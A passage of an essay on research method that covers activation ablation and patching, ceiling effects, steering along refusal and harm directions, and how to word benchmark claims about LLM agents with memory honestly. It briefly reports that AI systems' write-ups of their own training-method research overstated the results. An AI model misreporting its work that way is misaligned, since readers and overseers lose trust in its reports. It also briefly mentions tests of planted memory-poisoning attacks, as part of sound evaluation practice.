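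The gap between the first two groups was smaller on statements that were not used to choose the features (8.5% and 12.2%). The probe's direction did affect the model's answers, since deleting all of it changed 18% of them. But the model's reasons cannot be inferred directly from the probe's weights.

The link between a probe and behaviour also varies between models. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports near-perfect probes at every layer of Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. Changing the activations along the probe's direction had a selective effect of 33 points in Chameleon-7B but no detectable one in BAGEL.

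Attempts to make models succeed by pushing their activations towards "success" have had mixed results. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing the direction, and none consistently raised success on new questions, although the tests were small. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) reports that a similar push improved an agent's accuracy, but calls the experiments preliminary.

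### Changing activations and rerunning

An experiment on activations has four steps:

1. Choose the units to test, such as neurons or features, using one set of inputs.
2. Replace their values while the network runs.
3. Run the same inputs through the intact and the altered network, and compare the results.
4. Do the same with random units that fire about as often and as strongly, and check the result on fresh inputs.

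The replacement in step 2 can be zero, the unit's mean over many inputs, or its value on a different input. Researchers call the last option patching. Zero may be a value that the unit never takes in normal use. The mean is more typical and removes the information the unit carried about this particular input. Patching uses a value that occurred on another input, and shows what changes when the unit carries information from that input.

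Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three on one scale. If a unit has the value a on a true statement and a′ on a matching false one, and m is the midpoint between them, a replacement value v has the dose

λ = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 swaps in the value for the false statement. Suppose the unit's value is 6 for true and 2 for false. A dose of 0 then sets the unit to the midpoint, 4, and setting the unit to zero is a dose of 2 × 4/(−4) = −2. This pushes the unit past 2, its value for "false", so the experiment adds evidence for the wrong answer instead of only removing evidence for the right one.

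In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) followed all four steps to study self-correction. They asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain ordinary subjects, such as how to calculate a probability. As it answered, they added an unrelated feature, such as one for body positions, to its activations at every token. The model broke off and started again in 7.4% of 4,877 responses, and in 3.8% its last attempt was better than its first. Without the added feature, none of the five models they tested restarted.

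They then looked for features that activated differently depending on whether an answer matched its question or belonged to another one. They found 26, and setting these to zero cut restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% and successful self-corrections from 3.8% to 2.8%. If the responses are independent, the 95% interval for the drop in self-corrections is about 0.3 to 1.7 points. The model's first attempts were about as good as before, so the ablation had not simply damaged its answers.

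The comparison was three random groups of 26 features, matched to the chosen group for how often and how strongly they fired. When these were set to zero, successful self-corrections rose slightly, to 4.2%. On 20 new prompts, setting the chosen features to zero again reduced self-correction, by 30% to 45%. This is good evidence that the 26 chosen features contribute to self-correction, but three random groups are few. If the chosen group were no different from the random ones, it would still have the lowest rate of the four one time in four.

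The features' activations did not reveal their effect on self-correction. Roughly half of the features fired more on off-topic text, as off-topic detectors should, and the rest fired more on relevant text. Yet setting either half to zero reduced self-correction by a similar amount. McKenzie and colleagues therefore claim only that the features as a group help produce self-correction, not that they detect off-topic text.

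### When an ablation misleads

An ablation can remove the wrong thing without any sign of error. Juli Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested this on GPT-2 small, an old language model. Its 144 attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each layer mixes the outputs of its 12 heads before passing them on.

Suppose a layer has two heads, with outputs 1 and 3, and the mixing produces their sum and their difference, 4 and −2. To switch off the first head, the experimenter has to set its output to zero before the mixing, which gives 3 and −3. A naive program instead sets the first number to zero after the mixing, which gives 0 and −2. This leaves the first head's output in the second number and removes the second head's contribution to the first number.

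Juli Huang found the naive method in existing code and compared it with the correct one. The effects that the two methods assigned to the 144 heads were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and none of the five heads that the naive method ranked as most important were in the correct method's top five.

The choice of measure caused a second problem. On the main task, GPT-2 saw four words followed by the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. Its accuracy was 99.5% on this task and 0% on a comparison task, simple addition. Ablation cannot lower a score of 0%, so if accuracy were the measure, any head that mattered for copying would seem to matter only for copying. Accuracy can also hide damage on the main task, because the right word may lose much of its probability and still rank first.

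The study therefore used the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. It used half of the copying examples to select the five most important heads and the other half to test them. Switching off one of these heads lowered the log-probability by an average of 0.41, from about −0.83 to −1.24, which corresponds to a drop in the probability of the right answer from about 44% to 29%. None of 1,000 random groups of five heads had as large an average effect, nor did any of 1,000 groups from the same layers.

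These heads matter for copying, but they may not matter more for copying than for other tasks. Switching them off also lowered the log-probability of the right answer in the addition task by about 0.27, though accuracy would not have shown this harm. The gap between the effects on copying and addition was not significantly larger than for random heads (p = 0.078), and it shrank in a larger rerun (p = 0.27).

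A ceiling effect can also make results look erratic. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) patched activations between pairs of requests to find out what makes a Llama model refuse. The effects on refusal went in both directions because the model already refused nearly all the harmful requests. The same patches shifted its moral judgements consistently, which showed that the patching itself worked.

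In another of these tests, pushing a Llama model's activations along a direction associated with harm appeared to flip 23% of its replies. A later run also tested random pushes of the same size. In that run, pushing along the harm direction flipped no replies, while the random pushes flipped many. Flipped replies were therefore not evidence that the direction had anything to do with harm.

When an experimenter removes one unit, other units can also compensate for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this compensation comes from units that were already opposing the signal before the removal. Suppose one unit adds 10 to the score of the right answer, and a second unit, which responds to the first, subtracts 4. Removing the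 first unit also stops the second from subtracting 4, so the score falls by only 6. That drop is the correct total effect of the removal, but it understates the 10 that the first unit was adding.

In a test on four models that judged whether statements were true, 68 of 81 later units responded roughly in proportion to the signal from the main neurons, and 52 of those opposed it. The units were chosen for their association with words for truth and falsehood, so opposition may be less common elsewhere, and other forms of compensation may still exist. A true backup, which does nothing until the first unit fails, would be more misleading. If it restored 9 of the 10 points lost, the ablation would make the first unit look almost useless. The experimenter has to remove both units to see what they do, as with two search methods that find the same documents.

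### From the network to the system

The team in the running example can't run such an experiment now, because its model runs on the developer's own service. Suppose it switches to an open model and gets the same scores, 340 passes with the memory on and 335 with it off. It finds a group of features that fire when the prompt contains a retrieved note, sets them to zero and reruns the agent with the memory still on. The agent passes 310 tasks, while matched random features leave the score near 340. The two possible subtractions give very different results:

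features intact − features at zero = (340 − 310)/500 = 6.0 points

memory on − memory off = (340 − 335)/500 = 1.0 point

The 6.0-point difference shows that the network relied on those features for these tasks and prompts. It doesn't measure what the memory adds, because the altered network still receives the notes but has lost some of its ability to process them, and may also be worse at reading error messages or code. An intact network without notes keeps these abilities and can often find the fix another way, which is why it still passes 335 tasks. A claim that the memory improved the agent is about the 1.0-point difference, which the team can measure only by running the agent with its memory off.

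## Wording the claim to fit the evidence

The team in the running example now has six kinds of evidence about its agent. For each one, the table gives a sentence the team can defend and one it might be tempted to write.

| Evidence | Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| One arm | "With memory on, the agent passed 340 of 500 tasks (68.0%, 95% interval 63.9 to 72.1)." | "Memory lifts the agent to 68.0%." |
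| A rival's published score | "An earlier agent's published score is 61%, from an older model and a different harness." | "Our agent beats the earlier agent by 7 points." |
| The rival rerun on the team's stack | "On our stack, our agent passed 340 tasks and the earlier agent 332, in one run each." | "Our memory is worth 1.6 points." |
| An arm with no memory | "The agent passed 340 tasks with memory and 335 without, a difference of 1.0 point (95% interval −2.2 to +4.2)." | "Memory improves the agent." Also: "Memory makes no difference." |
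| A usage log | "The memory returned a note on 200 of the 500 tasks." | "Memory raises the pass rate by 20 points when the agent uses it." |
| An internal ablation | "Setting these features to zero cut the passes from 340 to 310. Matched random features left them near 340." | "Memory adds 6 points." |

Some of the sentences in the last column may be true, but the team would need other evidence to say so. The team can't claim either of the two opposite sentences about the no-memory arm, because its interval includes both a useful gain and a loss. Spencer (2026) words a similar result well in *Ground Truth First*, which tests memory systems on simulated users. After nine weeks of history, one LLM judge scored a layered memory at 93.2% correct and a model that reread the entire history at 88.9%, but a second judge scored the rereading model higher. Spencer notes that "non-significance is not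 equivalence" and claims only that neither method is a robust winner.

A team that replaces one component with another learns which of the two works better, but not whether either is better than having none. Zhang points out that a better retriever can beat a weaker one even when the agent would do better without retrieval. In that case, the team can correctly write that "the new retriever beats the old one", but not that "retrieval helps".

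The claim should also name the outcome the evaluator measured. Zhang describes a customer-support study in which fine-tuning made four models better at producing the next turn of a recorded conversation. When the models had to carry whole conversations, they completed at most 8 of 77 workflows that needed tools, and none succeeded on the study's strictest measure. The test may have rejected some valid solutions because it required exact matches to the reference tool calls. Even so, a summary should say that the models got better at producing the next turn, not that they got better at customer support.

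### One abstract, written four times

After its first run, the team can write:

> We present an agent with a memory module that saves notes and returns them when they look relevant. With memory on, the agent scores 68.0% on a benchmark of 500 tasks (95% interval 63.9 to 72.1, one run). We have not tested it with memory off.

The verb "scores" describes a result, while "boosts performance to 68.0%" implies a lower starting point that nobody has measured. The last sentence is needed because when an abstract opens with a memory module, readers may credit the module with the score.

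The team then finds the earlier agent's published score:

> We present an agent with a memory module that saves notes and returns them when they look relevant. With memory on, the agent scores 68.0% on a benchmark of 500 tasks (95% interval 63.9 to 72.1, one run). An earlier agent scored 61% in published results, but it used an older model, a different harness and a limit of 50 steps. We do not know how much of the gap comes from these differences.

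Next, it reruns the earlier agent on its own stack:

> We present an agent with a memory module that saves notes and returns them when they look relevant. We ran our agent and an earlier agent once each, with the same model, harness, budget and grader. Ours passed 340 of 500 tasks (68.0%), and the earlier agent, whose published score is 61%, passed 332 (66.4%). The agents differ in their prompts and planning as well as in memory.

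Finally, it runs its own agent without the memory:

> We present an agent with a memory module that saves notes and returns them when they look relevant. The agent passed 340 of 500 tasks with memory on (68.0%) and 335 with memory off (67.0%), a gain of 1.0 point that we cannot distinguish from zero (95% interval −2.2 to +4.2). The runs cost $410 with memory on and $350 with it off. An earlier agent, rerun on the same stack, passed 332 tasks.

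The last version is the least exciting, but it is the only one that helps somebody decide whether to add this memory to an agent. It gives the extra cost and shows that a gain of more than about 4 points on tasks like these is unlikely. It also corrects the impression a reader might have formed from the 7-point gap.

### Titles, tables and type

Many readers see only the title, the abstract and the main table. If those parts overstate the result, a disclaimer elsewhere in the paper is unlikely to correct the claim for these readers.

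*Tracing the Evolution of Oracle Bone Characters Across Three Millennia* (Fu, Xu et al., 2026) describes a system that matches characters inscribed on Chinese oracle bones about three thousand years ago to their later forms. It is not an LLM system, but the paper has the same kinds of tables as papers on agents. The full system ranked the correct match first for 72.5% of characters, compared with 62.2% without the component for modeling change between historical periods. The paper says that such ablation "differences do not establish causal component contributions", because outsiders cannot verify the runs. It also calls the system's 9.7-point lead over the best rival in the main table "an arithmetic difference".

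These sentences withdraw claims that still appear in the rest of the paper. The system's scores are in bold in the main table. The ablation table keeps its significance symbols, despite a warning in the caption that nobody has independently verified them. The research question for that table is what each component contributes, and the method "improves" decipherment according to the limitations section. A modified version of one rival also reached 72.5%, but this result is in an appendix and not in the main table. Removing the bold type and the symbols, and adding the tied rival to the main table, would have helped a hurried reader more than the disclaimers do.

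Bold type usually marks the best number in a column, so its meaning depends on which systems the table includes. Spencer's main table for short histories bolds the layered memory's 799 correct answers out of 825 and notes that it came first by 22. A later section reports that the model that reread the whole history got 808. The abstract also gives this result, and the table is right about the memory systems it lists, but anyone who copies the table into a slide would leave out the highest score. It is safer to include the strongest simple baseline in the main table and to use bold only for differences that pass a test described in the caption.

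A caption can also give only one side of a comparison. Fischer and colleagues chart the results of their system, Munin, and mark the published accuracy of PaperQA2, an earlier research assistant, as a dotted line. They report in the text that PaperQA2 was trained on parts of the benchmark, which favours PaperQA2, and that Munin answered only the 199 questions whose source papers were in its library, which probably favours Munin. The caption includes only the warning about PaperQA2's training.

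An arrow between two scores suggests that one thing changed into another. Spencer writes 96% → 72% for one memory's recall of early facts in the third week and the ninth, which is appropriate because both scores come from the same system as its history grows. In the running example, "61 → 68" would wrongly suggest a before and after, because the scores come from two agents on two stacks. Arrows in a column heading that show whether higher or lower is better don't have this problem.

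Relative percentages can make one result look like several. The team could describe its results in any of these ways:

| Comparison | Difference in points | Relative rise in passes | Relative fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory on against memory off | 1.0 | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| New agent against the earlier agent's published score | 7.0 | 11.5% | 17.9% |

Reports on the same agent could use either "cuts failures by 18%" or "gains 1.0 point." A ratio like the first is harmless if both scores appear beside it. Fischer and colleagues write that their harness "more than doubles" accuracy, and they give both scores, 38.7% and 87.4%, in the same sentence. On another day the model scored 42.2% without the harness, and 87.4% is still more than twice that.

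Titles leave little room for conditions. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, studied a judge that solves each task itself and then accepts only answers that match its own. The title sounds like a general law, but the evidence comes mainly from one of four small programming tasks. The title is still defensible, because a judge that accepts whatever matches its own answer will accept its own mistakes. Gozel is more careful in the text about the result that only an experiment could show. In one run, the programs the search selected ended up exactly as correct as the judge's own faulty solution, which Gozel calls "an observation from one seed, not a law", and a second run ended with better programs.

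A title such as "Memory Makes Agents Better" has no such reasoning to support it, and the team's 1.0-point difference would not justify it either. "A Coding Agent with a Note-Taking Memory" describes the same work without claiming a result.

### Stating a limit and keeping to it

A good limiting sentence states which conclusion the evidence doesn't support and what would be needed to reach it. Spencer says it compares complete memory systems, "not isolated components", since the systems differ in how they write, store and retrieve notes and in how many tokens they use. Spencer found the agent missed 24.2% of questions when the memory had stored the relevant fact badly or not at all, and 1.6% when it had stored the fact correctly. The paper calls this "a strong association, not a causal isolation", because some facts may be hard both to store and to use. It says that combining each way of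 writing notes with each way of storing them, under the same token budget, would settle the matter.

The paper is less careful about its main result, a change in the ranking of memory systems as histories grow. It lists the cause as "isolated". The memory that fell behind has a fixed size and deletes old entries, and its score dropped on questions about early facts. The model that reread the whole history still answered almost all of those questions correctly. Deletion is a likely explanation, but a memory that deletes nothing also fell from 88.9% to 70.4% on the same kind of question, which Spencer attributes to poor retrieval. Isolating the effect of deletion would require another arm that uses the same memory with a larger size limit.

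Spencer words the security results more narrowly. One of the memory systems resisted all 14 planted attacks in three trials each. "Zero failures in 42 trials" would be accurate but would make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the trials repeat the same 14 attacks. If the system fell for a share p of such attacks, its chance of resisting 14 independent ones would be (1 − p)¹⁴. That chance is 5% when p is about 19%, so the result rules out only failure rates above about 19%. Spencer therefore claims that the system resists this class of attack, but does not call it secure.

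Before presenting their results, Fischer and colleagues say they will ignore differences below about three points, which they treat as within their measurement floor. Elsewhere they put the floor at 3.5 points. The higher number is safer, because two runs of the model without its harness differed by 3.5 points with nothing changed between them. It is still a rough guide, because it comes from only a few repeats.

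The paper does not apply the rule everywhere. The abstract says that with network access off, both versions of Munin that use Qwen models "still exceed" PaperQA2's published accuracy of 66.0%. One scored 70.4% and the other scored 66.3%, which is 0.3 points above PaperQA2. The paper also attributes the gap to how Munin retrieves and checks evidence, although nobody ran PaperQA2 on the same stack. This sentence would fit the evidence: "With network access off, the two Qwen versions scored 70.4% and 66.3% on the 199 questions whose sources we hold; PaperQA2's published score is 66.0%."

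### What papers disclose

Readers can judge such sentences only if papers report repeats and uncertainty, and many do not. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, audited papers that use a language model as a judge. Five search queries, which Anand preregistered, found 628 papers from 2024 to 2026. Anand drew a random sample of 320 and obtained usable codings for 312, of which 227 compared systems using such a judge. Among those 227 papers:

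| Disclosure | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Names the judge model | 207 | 91.2% |
| States the number of test questions | 159 | 70.0% |
| Reports any uncertainty | 104 | 45.8% |
| States the judge's exact version | 88 | 38.8% |
| Says whether the evaluation was repeated | 45 | 19.8% |

The paper gives only percentages, and the number of papers is 92 in its table caption but 227 in its text. Only 227 is consistent with the reported 19.8%, since no whole number of papers out of 92 rounds to that percentage.

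A language model coded the papers. A person who coded 30 of them without seeing the model's answers counted 5 that reported whether the evaluation was repeated, while the model counted 6. The two agreed less about uncertainty, for which the abstract gives a range of 46% to 67%. The 19.8% may be too high because the coding also counted papers that called the judge twice only to swap the order of the answers, but some other papers may have repeated their evaluations without reporting it. The audit does not cover benchmarks that grade agents with tests.

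Anand also compared published gains with measured noise. Seventeen of the papers reported an improvement on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation tasks in which a language model scores the responses. Converted to a scale from 0 to 5, the median improvement was 0.17 points. Anand estimates that two systems have to differ by 0.54 points before the difference can be distinguished from noise, and all 17 improvements were smaller than that.

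Anand measured that threshold with a panel of judges that included a deliberately weak one, and the threshold includes the disagreement between them. It therefore applies to the claim that a new system is better whichever judge scores it. Repeating the evaluation with the same judge could support the narrower claim that this judge scored the new system 0.2 points higher.

People also make errors when they summarise results, including results from the sources they cite. Gozel matched every quantitative claim in the study's scoring criteria to a verbatim quotation from the source, and 5 of 15 claims in the first draft failed the check. The check takes little effort and is worth copying, although it doesn't show whether the source's experiment supported the claim.

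Research write-ups by AI systems need the same scrutiny. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that two models had tried to invent a training method as good as one humans had recently developed. The models fell far short, and their write-ups overstated the results.

### Three objections

Some evaluators will object that readers need comparisons, because a score of 68.0% alone means little to someone choosing between agents. The second and third abstracts above give readers a comparison without overstating the results.

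Reporting more comparisons can also make a claim less misleading. On short histories, Spencer's layered memory scored 96.8% and an agent with no memory scored 15.2%, a gain of 81.6 points. A model that reread the full history scored 97.9%. The gain shows that the agent needs access to the past, but the 97.9% shows that it can be accurate on histories this short without a memory system. The advantage of the memory on these histories is that the model reads less text for each question.

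Controls also cost money, sometimes a lot. Spencer's original study made 34,076 calls to language models. Rereading the full history as a baseline and grading the answers with a second judge took another 18,721, an increase of 55%. Without those calls, Spencer could not have known that the layered memory's lead over the full history at nine weeks depended on the judge. Small studies can be much cheaper. Gozel's whole experiment, with its controls and repeats, cost about £27. A team that can't afford a control can still publish its score with a narrower claim.

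Heavy caveats can bury real gains. Nearly every table in the oracle-bone paper has a warning that something is unverified, and after a few pages it is hard to tell which warnings matter. Writers can avoid this by putting the limit in the claim itself. "A gain of 48.7 points on 199 questions (95% interval 40.7 to 56.8)" needs no "may" or "appears to", and it is more informative than a paragraph of general caution.

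Anand's data also show no sign that papers disclosing more about their evaluations have weaker results. Among papers that gave both the judge and the number of questions, 14 of 35 improvements exceeded the MT-Bench threshold, compared with 6 of 25 among the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the comparison is rough because most of the papers used benchmarks other than MT-Bench.

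If a model performs better with a complete package than without it, a team can claim the gain without knowing which part caused it. Fischer and colleagues, for example, can report the gain from the whole Munin harness without testing any of its roughly 45 tools separately.

They go further when they say that the harness, "rather than the specific model", makes the system useful. Without the harness, a third model, gpt-oss-20b, scored 40.7%, slightly above the main Qwen model's 38.7%. With the harness, gpt-oss-20b reached 56.3% and the Qwen model 87.4%. The harness helped both, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the model. The evidence supports a strong claim: "The harness raised accuracy with all three models we tested, by 16 to 53 points."

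### Questions for a reviewer

The order of these questions matters, because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. What do the title and abstract claim: a score, a lead over another system, the effect of a component, or an explanation of that effect?
2. Which two runs produced the difference? If there is only one run, the paper has a score and should present it as one.
3. What else differed between the two runs? Check the model version, prompts, budget, tasks and grader, and whether both sides had the same amount of tuning.
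4. Did the authors run the strongest simple alternative, and does its score appear in the main table?
5. How does the difference compare with the variation between unchanged runs? Look for an interval, the number of tasks and the number of comparisons that the authors tried.
6. If the paper says that two systems perform equally well, did the authors choose a margin before they saw the results, and does the whole interval lie within it?
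7. If the paper explains why the component works, which experiment would have come out differently had the explanation been wrong? A usage log or a pattern in the model's activations is not enough.
8. After reading the limitations, does every claim in the title, abstract, captions and bold type still hold? If one does not, ask the authors to change the claim itself, since another caveat will not reach the people who read only the abstract.
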